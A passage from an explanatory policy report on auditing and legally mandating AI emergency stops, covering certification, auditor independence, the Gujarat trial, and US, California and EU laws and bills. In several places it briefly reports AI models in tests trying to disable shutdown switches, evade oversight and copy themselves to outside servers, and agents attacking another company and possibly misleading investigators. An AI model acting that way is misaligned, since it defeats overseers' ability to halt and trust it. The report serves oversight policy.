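|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | Nobody outside the developer is involved | The developer | Sign a false statement |
| Bought audit | The developer | The developer | Hire a lenient firm, or leave the detector out of the scope |
| Accredited certification | The developer, from a list of accredited firms | The developer | Hire the most lenient firm on the list |
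| State inspection | The state | Taxpayers, or the industry through fees | Restore the stop before the visit |

### What accreditation and ISO certificates cover

Accreditation bodies, such as UKAS in Britain and ANAB in the United States, check whether a certification firm has competent auditors, manages its conflicts of interest and follows consistent procedures. Their assessors read some of the firm's files and watch some of its auditors at work. They don't repeat the audits, so they wouldn't test the payment agent's emergency stop themselves.

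The best-known certificate for AI companies is based on ISO/IEC 42001, a standard published in December 2023. It covers a company's management system, meaning its policies, responsibilities and procedures for AI work. The company has to assess the risks of its AI systems, decide how to treat them, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. An annex lists possible controls, and the company must justify leaving any out. The company also decides which parts of its business the certificate covers. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for the firms that issue these certificates, including what their auditors must know about AI.

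A company can therefore hold a valid certificate while its emergency stop is disabled. Suppose the payment agent's developer raises the detector's threshold from 0.5 to 0.99, writes a risk assessment and has a manager sign it. The detector now catches a fifth of frauds, but the developer has followed its procedure. A certification auditor who saw the change might object to the risk assessment, but auditors read only a sample of the records, and the standard doesn't require them to plant a fraudulent payment.

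The certificate still helps prevent carelessness, because a company that follows the standard keeps records that a later auditor can use. A customer who wants assurance about the stop itself needs a product certificate, which requires the certifier to test the product against fixed criteria. The AI standards described earlier don't yet contain such criteria for an agent's emergency stop.

### The Gujarat trial

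The best evidence on auditors' independence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required plants with high pollution potential to hire an outside auditor every year, who sent the readings to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a randomised trial, run with the regulator, in which about half of 473 plants were assigned to a different arrangement for two years.

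For those plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random. Each auditor received a flat fee from a central pool. Soon after the audits, engineers returned unannounced to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers' readings.

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust), while the researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Across pollutants, auditors falsely reported compliance in about 29% of readings, and the new arrangement reduced these false reports by about 80%. Some auditors worked under both arrangements at once and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing dishonest auditors.

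Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much pollution varied between plants), a moderate effect compared with the change in the reports. The heaviest polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator, made the largest cuts. Because the researchers introduced the reforms as a package, the trial can't show how much random assignment would achieve without the central pool or the re-checks.

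### How far the result applies to AI

AI auditors have described a similar pressure. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories so that the laboratories keep working with them, CalMatters reported. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the State Assembly, said evaluators had told her they had to be careful because they wanted to be let back in (Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026)). Neither described a false report. Auditors under this pressure are more likely to soften their wording or avoid asking a question.

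A rough calculation shows that an audit firm has less financial reason to hide a suppressed emergency stop when it has more clients. Suppose a firm has four clients, each worth $1 million over the next five years. If it reports that one client has suppressed a stop, it loses that client and keeps $3 million. If it hides the suppression, it keeps all $4 million unless a re-check exposes it, in which case it loses everything. If the probability of exposure is q, hiding is worth an average of (1 − q) × $4 million, which is more than $3 million when q is below 25%. For a firm with k equal clients, the threshold is 1/k, so a firm with only one client has a financial reason to lie unless exposure is certain.

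Only a few companies build the most advanced models, so their auditors have few possible clients, and the re-check rate would have to be high. If auditors were assigned at random, an honest report would no longer lose the auditor a client, and a re-check rate of 5% would be enough unless the developer offered a bribe of more than $200,000 (5% of $4 million). This calculation leaves out conscience and reputation, which make many auditors more honest than it implies.

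Having only three qualified firms weakens the arrangement in other ways. Each firm can expect to return to the same developer every third year on average, and its staff may hope for a job there. The regulator would also hesitate to ban one of the three. If it only suspended a firm for a year for lying, the firm would lose a fifth of its income, or $800,000, which is less than the $1 million it would lose by telling the truth about a client that can drop it.

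The Gujarat method is better suited to testing an emergency stop than to answering most questions about AI. Two engineers who press the same button and read the same bank records should get the same answer, while experts can disagree about whether a model is dangerous. The re-check therefore doesn't need scarce AI specialists.

The developer can change a setting between the audit and the re-check, so if the second engineer finds the stop disabled, the first auditor's report may still have been accurate when it was written. The first auditor should keep the hash of the tested software and the bank's records of the test so that the second engineer can tell a false report from a later change.

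The plants in Gujarat also knew that the regulator would read the audit reports and could punish them. Honest findings about an AI agent's emergency stop would achieve less if only the developer saw them.

### AI audit rules and pledges

By November 2026, several laws and promises covered AI audits, but none of those in force or signed specifically required anyone to test an emergency stop.

| Arrangement | Is an audit compulsory? | Who chooses the auditor | Must the auditor examine a stop? |
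|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | No | The developer | No |
| California AB 1405 | No | The developer, from a register | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly from 2028, for the largest developers | The developer | Only if the developer's safety framework includes one |
| White House accord | No; six companies have promised one | The company | Not by name |
| Embedded evaluators | No; Anthropic and OpenAI have promised them | The company | Depends on the agreement |
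| California's November 2026 recommendations | Yes, if they become law | Possibly the state | Probably, since developers would have to show they can shut models down |

#### California

Governor Gavin Newsom signed both California laws on 9 September 2026. SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to designate "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in AI risk. They must be free of the audited company's control, and they may accept market-rate payment from it only if the payment doesn't depend on the result. This rule removes the most direct financial pressure, but auditors who want repeat business still have a reason to please the developer, which can pay in full for a critical report and then hire someone else.

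SB 813 explicitly doesn't require developers to be audited. It also leaves much of the method to the auditors, who propose their own metrics when they apply. An earlier draft would have created a state commission to write standards for assessing AI systems, according to a California State Assembly analysis. That commission could have written a standard for emergency stops. The signed law instead has working groups to help identify standards.

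AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and, from 2029, bans unregistered firms from conducting "covered" audits, according to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it, and those who break the rules can lose their registration. A guide published by Mondaq, *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, adds that auditors can't review their own earlier work or assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for the same matter at the audited company within the past 12 months.

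AB 1405 covers an audit only if it assesses controls that a company needs to comply with state law. If a customer hires an engineer to test the payment agent's emergency stop under a contract, the engineer probably wouldn't have to register. That keeps the test cheap, but the bill's independence rules wouldn't apply to them.

Newsom then brought some deadlines forward by executive order. The criteria for verification organisations are now due by 1 May 2027 and the main work on the register by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026).

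#### Illinois

Illinois is the first US state to require such audits. Under SB 315, signed in July 2026, a developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither may have a financial interest in the other. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company at the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of its yearly revenue.

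The audit under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* checks compliance with the part of the law on safety frameworks, the documents in which developers explain how they manage catastrophic risks. In the version the state Senate passed, that part doesn't mention an emergency stop, but it requires developers to comply with their own frameworks. The auditor therefore has a reason to check the stop if the developer promises one in its framework, but otherwise has no commitment to compare it with.

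The law would rarely apply to the payment agent. Its developer may not train models, and the law counts a risk as catastrophic only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The company that supplies the agent's model might need an audit, but that audit wouldn't cover the detector someone else built around the model.

#### The White House accord

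On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord on AI safety (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies promised to monitor their models, have an internal team check the controls, work with an outside auditor or evaluator, and send the reports to an independent board committee. The accord does not appoint a common auditor or set a test method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*).

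The outside auditor is supposed to assess whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to the wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). An emergency stop could count as a control. But a detector that writes to a log instead of halting anything would pass if the company intended it to work that way. The auditor would need to judge against the stated conditions, not the company's present intentions.

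#### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a laboratory with continuing access. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded third-party evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company would match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI. Both commitments cover evaluation in general, so whether anyone tests the emergency stop depends on the terms of each arrangement.

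An embedded evaluator could catch a change that an auditor who visits once a year would miss, such as when the payment agent's setting switched from "live" to "simulate" on day 30. But an evaluator who shares a building with the developer's staff for a year may come to see problems as they do, and the developer can end the arrangement.

According to Jefferson Public Radio, more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September 2026 asking companies to admit several evaluation groups, give them the same access as the company's own safety staff, and leave them full editorial control. Having several groups would make a disabled emergency stop harder to hide, because the developer would have to mislead all of them.

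### California's November proposals

On 18 November 2026, California published recommendations developed with four outside experts. Under these proposals, the state would set baseline standards, and companies would need independent testing during training, development and use (Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026)). Developers would also have to show that they could shut down their models in an emergency. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December.

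CalMatters lists a recommendation that the state license auditors, with the power to revoke the licences of those that lack independence or expertise. Another recommendation is that the state consider assigning auditors to evaluations, so that AI companies no longer hire their own.

This comes close to the first part of the Gujarat reform, but the recommendations that CalMatters lists don't include the other parts, a central pool for fees and random re-checks. Without a pool, a developer could still pay slowly or dispute the bill, and the state would have difficulty finding out, without re-checks, which auditors deserved to lose their licences. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, told Jefferson Public Radio that companies and governments should pay evaluators from shared funds, and Anthropic has endorsed shared funding.

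The panel also proposed funding a public computing service with a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors. This would widen the price gap between a thorough audit and a superficial one. A levy on the companies' revenue could raise the same money without giving them a reason to buy less auditing.

### Objections to compulsory audits

#### Cost

The inquiry into OpenAI's agents used about $400,000 of computing credits, The Next Web reported. OpenAI donated the credits, and the investigators used one of its models to read the agents' messages. They couldn't rule out that the model had misled them, since a version of it had taken part in the attack. An outside auditor that relies on such donations is hardly independent, but it may not be able to afford the work without them.

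But that inquiry had to reconstruct the actions of about 1,200 agents and the reasons for them. A stop audit mostly needs engineers, test payments and the bank's records. It could still be expensive for a small developer, which is a reason to set the number of drills according to the money or lives at risk. A central pool would also let large developers pay a larger share.

#### Secrecy

Developers worry that auditors will leak trade secrets or show attackers how to get around a stop. Illinois lets developers require on-site work, restrict note-taking and copying, and redact the published report. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted version, so a developer could remove the most important finding and the state might never read it.

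Most of what a customer needs to know about a stop isn't secret. An auditor can report that the red button cut off all 2,156 credentials in four seconds without explaining how. The auditor should also be allowed to leave with a hash of the tested settings. If the settings file contains little except a threshold, somebody could work out the threshold by hashing every likely value, but the developer can prevent this by adding a long random string to the file before it is hashed.

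#### Scarce expertise

Latham & Watkins expects few firms to qualify under the Illinois law at first. Financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety, and AI researchers may lack audit experience or the required independence.

The same people also move between laboratories, research institutes and government. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on California's AI law from the Carnegie Endowment, names 18 writers and advisers. By the time it appeared, one had moved to Anthropic, one to OpenAI and one to California's emergency office. Such moves are legitimate and spread knowledge. A strict ban on recent ties would exclude many of the people who understand these systems best.

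The shortage should be less severe for emergency stops. Engineers who test shutdown systems in chemical plants already know how to trace a stop from its trigger to the part that carries it out, and bank auditors know how to reconcile payments. A team could combine them with one or two specialists in AI agents, who would mainly judge whether planted frauds are realistic enough to test a detector.

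#### False confidence

A certificate from a poor auditor can be worse than none, because customers may stop checking for themselves. Siegel-Singh compares AI audits with bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers of bonds could shop around for the rating they wanted. According to a hearing summary on Citizen Portal, the California Chamber of Commerce opposed an earlier draft of AB 1405 partly on the grounds that a register without clear audit standards would create distrust.

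California's law may further tempt developers to choose the least demanding auditor. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq's guide suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor, so a developer could want one for its legal value.

Bauer-Kahan replies that strong legal requirements can prevent audits that are only for show. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when they are only meeting a legal requirement. Both may be right, in which case much depends on how demanding the minimum is. A rule that requires 20 presses of the red button, at times the auditor picks, is harder to satisfy with paperwork than one that requires "an audit of controls".

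Publishing the audit's method along with its result would also help, as Siegel-Singh recommends, because other evaluators could then judge the work. AB 1405 already requires each report to describe the audit's limitations. The payment agent's customers should receive that description with the certificate, especially if the auditor tested only the stop button and not the detector.

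## Laws that require AI systems to have a working stop

An auditor who finds a disabled emergency stop may have no legal violation to report. By early December 2026, the European Union had passed two laws that require stops on certain systems, but neither requirement applied yet. The US Congress and California had only proposals.

| Law or proposal | Status in early December 2026 | What must be stoppable | Who checks |
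|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Passed; applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | High-risk AI systems | Usually the developer, before sale |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Passed; applies from 20 January 2027 | Most machines | Usually the manufacturer, before sale |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Proposed; in a House committee | The costliest AI systems with the highest revenue | The Department of Homeland Security, after an emergency order |
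| AI Emergency Button Act | Proposed; one senator blocked a fast-track vote | Advanced AI models sold in the US | The company would control its own switch |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Proposed | AI agents on the networks of federal agencies and contractors | The organisation that uses the agents |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed; in House committees | Models named in an emergency order | An outside auditor checks the developer's safety framework every year |
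| California's November recommendations | Proposed; need legislation | Large AI systems | Developers would have to demonstrate a shutdown |

### The EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, which developers must design so that a person can oversee them in use. That person must be able to bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. The requirement applies only as far as is "appropriate and proportionate", and Article 14 sets no time limit for the halt. It also lets developers leave some oversight measures to the customer, so a developer might argue that the stop was the customer's responsibility.

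The Act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring, credit scoring, policing and running critical infrastructure. It doesn't include paying suppliers, so the payment agent would probably fall outside Article 14. But suppose the same developer also sells an agent that screens job applicants. If the developer disconnects that agent's stop button, the customer's staff can no longer halt the agent, and the developer breaches Article 14 whatever its motive. If the developer weakens a detector that halts the agent automatically, the breach is less clear, because the clause covers stops triggered by a person. The change might still breach the Act's duties on accuracy or risk management.

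For nearly all the listed uses, including hiring, the developer assesses its own system, so no outsider has to test the stop before the product goes on sale. Biometric systems, such as face recognition, need an outside assessor unless the developer has followed the official standards. AI in products such as lifts and medical devices goes through the usual assessment for that product. The developer has to repeat the assessment after a substantial change, but a developer that deliberately disabled a stop would be assessing its own misconduct.

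National authorities can investigate later. They can demand documents, and source code if other checks don't settle the question. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for AI in regulated products. In July 2026, an amending law moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Most systems on the market before those dates will be exempt unless their developers significantly change the design. Until December 2027, the hiring agent's developer could disconnect the agent's stop without breaching Article 14.

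### The EU's Machinery Regulation

The Machinery Regulation replaces a 2006 directive that already requires emergency stops on most machines. The main exceptions are hand-held machines and those on which an emergency stop wouldn't reduce the risk.

Most manufacturers will assess their own machines, but an outside body must examine a safety function if it relies on machine learning and its behaviour can evolve. A warehouse robot with an ordinary stop button could therefore go on sale without an outside body examining the button. A learning system that stops the robot when somebody steps in front of it would need an outside examination.

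A manufacturer that disabled either stop would be in breach, because the machine would no longer meet the safety requirements the manufacturer had claimed it met. The breach would be especially clear for the button, because nothing may prevent a machine from stopping after a stop command. The regulation is stricter here than the AI Act because it has no general exception for stops that a developer considers disproportionate.

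### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) in the U.S. House on 23 July 2026. It would cover an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at market prices. The company would also have to offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The company that supplies the payment agent's model might meet both tests, but the agent's developer probably wouldn't. The Department of Homeland Security would update these definitions every year.

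#### What a company must be able to stop

A covered company would need the technical ability to do four things:

- stop the model from producing output;
- end users' access;
- suspend particular accounts or patterns of use;
- shut the whole system down.

All four act on the model or on access to it, so an agent's queued payments and scheduled jobs would continue. The bill sets no time limit for a shutdown and doesn't require companies to test one. The department would have 180 days after the bill becomes law to publish standards for shutting systems down, but these would be voluntary.

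#### When the government checks

The bill's audit comes near the end of a sequence that starts with an incident:

1. The company reports a "covered incident" within 15 days of becoming aware of it.
2. The department decides that a covered incident has occurred and orders a proportionate response, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.
3. The company preserves the model's weights and records, notifies users where practicable, and confirms that it has carried out the order.
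4. The department verifies this through an audit, the system's data, an on-site inspection or another forensic review.

If the developer had disabled the stop, the department might learn this only during an emergency. The company's confirmation also triggers the audit, so a company that never confirmed would defy the order but wouldn't trigger the mandatory audit. Another clause still lets the department issue subpoenas and open investigations. It could use those powers to examine a stop before anything went wrong, but it wouldn't have to.

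#### Whether a disabled stop is a breach

A company that disabled its shutdown capability would violate the duty to maintain one. But the violation wouldn't necessarily be a covered incident, the kind of event that the company must report and that allows the department to issue an order.

The bill lists four kinds of covered incident. Three concern the AI system's own conduct: unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage, concealment from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and loss of control. The fourth is sabotaging or interfering with a lawful instruction to shut the system down. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* describes this as sabotage by the AI, but the clause doesn't specify who has to commit it. If somebody gave a lawful order and the system kept running because the developer had disconnected the stop, the department could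 plausibly treat that as interference. But if nobody had yet tried to use the stop, there would be no instruction to interfere with, so there would be no incident to report.

Incidents also don't count if they happen during "red-teaming or other structured testing", meaning deliberate attempts to find a system's weaknesses under controlled conditions. The bill is a poor match for the incident that drew attention to it, the July break-in at Hugging Face. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, claims that the bill addresses the problems that incident caused. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the break-in began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI hadn't released. Lieu could reply that an agent has left a controlled test once it attacks another company. Even then, the model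 was unreleased, and the bill covers only systems that a company makes available to others. The text on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, which may explain the mismatch.

#### Penalties and the 30-day clause

The department could fine a company up to $2 million a day for a violation, or up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. It would have to consider how culpable the company was and whether it had disclosed the violation voluntarily.

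However, a minor violation, or a "technical defect" that causes a violation, doesn't count if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovery. This is reasonable for a real fault, such as an update that accidentally disconnects the halt service. But suppose a developer disables its stop on purpose for a year before an inspector finds out. The maximum fine would be 365 × $2 million, or $730 million. If the developer persuaded the department that the cause was a technical defect, and restored the stop within 30 days, it would pay nothing.

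A deliberately changed setting shouldn't count as a defect, and disabling an emergency stop is hardly minor. But the bill doesn't define "defect" or "minor", or state whose discovery starts the 30 days. To reject this excuse, an inspector would need evidence of who changed the setting and why. Congress could fix this by limiting the clause to unintentional defects that the company itself finds and reports.

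#### Prospects

On 26 November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, Broadband Breakfast reported. Lieu wanted it to pass before the current Congress ended in early January, when unfinished bills lapse.

Lieu will then join the leadership of a House with a new Democratic majority. Democrats won at least 259 seats there and 56 of 100 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). That isn't enough to override a presidential veto, and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that President Trump has resisted anything that could hinder the industry. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring sees bipartisan interest in mandatory kill switches but considers the timing and scope of any law uncertain.

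### The other federal bills

#### The AI Emergency Button Act

Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, wants every advanced AI model sold in the United States to have a kill switch that the company would control. In mid-September, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that the Senate had no timetable for a vote on his bill or two other AI bills. Kennedy later asked the Senate to fast-track his bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can refuse. A News reports that Rand Paul, another Republican, blocked the request and proposed a committee to study the risks instead. Kennedy rejected the idea because another study could cause more delay.

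A disabled switch would defeat the purpose of Kennedy's bill. But if only the company controls the switch, nobody else can tell that it has stopped working unless the law also gives an outsider the right to test it.

#### The Stop Rogue AI Act

*Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (Rep. Josh Gottheimer's office, 2026) describes a bill that would instead give powers to the organisations that use agents. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, to write standards for finding every agent on a network, verifying who built it and monitoring what it does. Organisations should also be able to revoke an agent's access at any time. Federal agencies and contractors would have to build these safeguards into how they buy and deploy agents. The standards would be guidance for other companies.

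Of the four federal bills, this one comes closest to solving the payment agent's problem. If the customer can revoke the agent's access to the company's network without asking the developer, the developer can't suppress that stop by changing its own software. But the customer can't revoke access they don't know about, such as a second set of bank credentials. The bill requires a continuous inventory of agents, which would help only if the inventory included their credentials.

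Gottheimer's office announced on 9 September that he and Mike Lawler, a Republican, had introduced the bill. A week later, WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) still listed it as awaiting formal introduction.

#### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, deals with catastrophic risk in general. Its main duties would apply to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, if they also met revenue and spending thresholds. These developers would have to publish a safety framework, comply with it, and hire an outside auditor every year to check their compliance.

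The bill doesn't list an emergency stop among the framework's required contents, although a new Commerce Department official would set minimum requirements and could add one. A developer that promised a stop in its framework and then disabled it would be in breach, as under the Illinois law, and could be fined up to $1 million a day. If the developer hadn't promised a stop, disabling it might not breach anything until the government needed it.

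Under the bill's emergency powers, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", which roughly means a present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Unlike the AI Kill Switch Act, this power covers models that a developer uses only internally. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office puts the penalty for violating an order at up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations would be crimes. A developer that couldn't comply because it had disabled its own stop would struggle to argue that its failure was innocent.

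The two House bills could also conflict. Trahan's summary describes Commerce's power as the only way for any federal body to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The AI Kill Switch Act would give Homeland Security a similar power after an incident. If an incident was still under way, both departments might claim authority, or a company might challenge Homeland Security's order by arguing that only Commerce could issue it.

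LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, with a second referral to the science committee. As introduced, the bill would also bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas such as outside audits, which could weaken California's plans to have someone verify shutdowns. According to Broadband Breakfast, Trahan published a revised summary on 19 November under which the bill would preserve more protective state laws, but had not yet released new bill text.

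### California's three attempts

#### The vetoed bill

In 2024, California came close to requiring developers of the largest AI models to build a shutdown capability before they began training. The final text of the bill, SB 1047, defined a full shutdown as halting the training, the model and its derivatives, but only where the developer controlled them. Developers would also have had to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. Outside auditors would have checked compliance, so a developer that broke the law by disabling its shutdown capability might have been caught before an emergency.

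Governor Newsom vetoed the bill. He called it "well-intentioned" but not the best way to protect the public, according to TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’*. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report certain incidents, but doesn't require a kill switch.

#### The executive order

Newsom issued an executive order on 18 September 2026 that returned to the idea of requiring a working stop. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that the order told two state agencies to recommend by 16 November how the law could require one. The order didn't bind AI companies, so a developer that disabled its stop wouldn't have violated it.

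#### The November recommendations

The resulting report proposes that companies develop what the Governor of California calls "verified risk-containment protocols" for shutting down their models. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, developers of large AI systems would have to show that they can shut them down in an emergency. If a company refused to contain a dangerous system, state officials could order an immediate shutdown.

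Requiring a demonstration improves on the AI Kill Switch Act because someone would see the stop work before a disaster. Legislators still have to decide who observes the demonstration, how often it takes place, and whether the developer chooses the date. The report also recommends that licensed auditors turn the state's standards into test procedures, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Those procedures could include unannounced tests and checks that the tested system matches the one in use.

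None of this is binding without legislation. Xavier Becerra, who will succeed Newsom as governor, has promised to work quickly with the legislature to put "real shutdown authority into law".

### Vague triggers and government misuse

Frazier (2026) objects in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers haven't made clear who would trigger a kill switch, what it would shut off and when using it would be justified. The AI Kill Switch Act's definition of loss of control supports the last objection. Under the Act, an AI system is out of control if, outside testing, it pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend. The definition sets no minimum level of harm, so read literally, it could cover a model that keeps offering customers unauthorised discounts.

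Lieu's office answers that the government's response would have to match the severity of the incident. The bill requires proportionate orders, but this mainly limits what the government may do, rather than when it may start. A minimum level of expected harm, as in the FRONTIER Act, would be a better answer, though it could delay action until the danger was obvious.

The federal government has already used another law to similar effect. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic couldn't check so many users' nationalities, so the order amounted to a worldwide shutdown, according to *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026). The article summarises an essay by Alan Rozenshtein, who argues that the government has enormous power over these models but no coherent rules for using it.

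Critics can cite this as a warning about giving officials a kill switch. Lieu's office instead concludes that the government needs a clear process so that it doesn't have to stretch an export law. But his bill wouldn't repeal that law, so officials could still use it if the new process seemed too slow. The proposals also differ in how well they would protect a company from an unjustified order.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | California's proposal |
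|---|---|---|---|
| What officials must find | A covered incident has occurred | An imminent catastrophic risk | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat, or a serious risk of losing human control |
| How long the order lasts | No set limit | 45 days at first, then renewable periods of up to 90 days | Until the imminent danger has passed |
| How the company can object | A petition within 48 hours, or an appeal to a federal court within 60 days | Usually a chance to respond before the first order; a hearing after it; courts generally only after a final order | A court challenge, with the possibility of a temporary injunction |

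Under the AI Kill Switch Act and California's proposal, the company would ordinarily have to obey an order before contesting it. That is sensible in an emergency, but it increases the harm from a mistaken or politically motivated order. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, if Homeland Security doesn't respond to a petition within five days, the petition counts as rejected. The FRONTIER Act would normally give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem and be heard before the first order, unless the risk was too imminent to wait. Once the government issued the order, the company would have to obey it while seeking a hearing. The government would have to prove its case at the hearing, but the company could wait more than a month for the decision.

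Kennedy would leave the switch with the companies to avoid government misuse. Lieu's bill also leaves physical control with the companies, which would carry out the government's order to stop. In either case, the government depends on the developer's stop, so it needs a way to check in advance whether that stop works.

### Services that depend on the model

Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Under the AI Kill Switch Act they almost certainly wouldn't, because such software would rarely meet the thresholds for cost and revenue. But the software might run on a model that did meet them, and an order to shut down that model could disable thousands of products at once, including some that nobody considers dangerous. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) goes further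 and argues that a kill switch would itself cause a catastrophe.

Lieu's bill would partly address this by requiring the department to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing its rules, along with milder measures such as slowing the model down or moving customers to a backup or an earlier version. California's recommendations call for the least restrictive measure that removes the threat. These provisions would work only if the backup already existed, and an earlier version of the model may share the fault that caused the emergency.

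Like false stops, the danger to services that depend on an AI system gives developers a defensible reason to weaken its stop. For example, a developer might delay a shutdown by ten minutes so that hospitals can switch to a backup. The rules could require the developer to state the delay, justify it, and show in a drill that the hospitals can switch over in that time.

### Copies that keep running

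A company can only shut down the machines it controls. Semafor notes that AI models have already tried to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable a shutdown switch. Supporters of the bill cite similar evidence. Hamza Chaudhry of FLI, an advocacy group that backs it, says models in controlled tests tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to outside servers. He concludes that the government needs the technical means and the legal authority to switch them off. A law can't guarantee that a company will find every stolen or escaped copy, but the company needs a working stop to halt even the copies on its own servers.

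People can also run copies legally if a developer has published the model's weights. SB 1047 dealt with this by limiting the duty to models the developer controlled. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would also cover modified versions and, in many cases, later models trained on the original's output. They would bind the developer and anyone who knowingly acted in concert with it, but not a stranger who had downloaded the weights months earlier. The AI Kill Switch Act only requires the department, when deciding which systems to cover, to consider how a developer makes its weights available.

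### A false baseline of safety

Requiring a stop could make the public feel safer than the evidence justifies. Lieu's office cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring developers to guarantee they could shut down their systems. Many of those voters would presumably assume that somebody tests the stops once such a law passes. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company's stop could exist only in its documents for years before anyone outside the company had to check it.

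Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligent AI, calls the bill a step in the right direction but says more work is needed. Broadband Breakfast reports that Lieu is drafting a separate bill on testing, auditing and disclosure.

Congress could also fix much of the problem with a small change to the existing bill. The department already has to verify a shutdown after an emergency order, so the bill could also require the same inspectors to verify a drill once or twice a year, on a date they choose. They could start with a single account or a small group of servers to avoid interrupting dependent services, and order a full shutdown only when a backup was ready. A developer that had disabled its stop would then risk being caught before an emergency.

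## Duties to disclose that a stop has been disabled

Under most AI laws, a developer can disable a stop without telling anyone and break no disclosure rule until somebody gets hurt. These laws generally require developers to describe their safety measures before release and to report serious incidents afterwards, but they cover changes made between release and an incident much less thoroughly. Rules for cars are stricter in some respects. One requires manufacturers to list everything that can weaken a protective system.

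### Four duties

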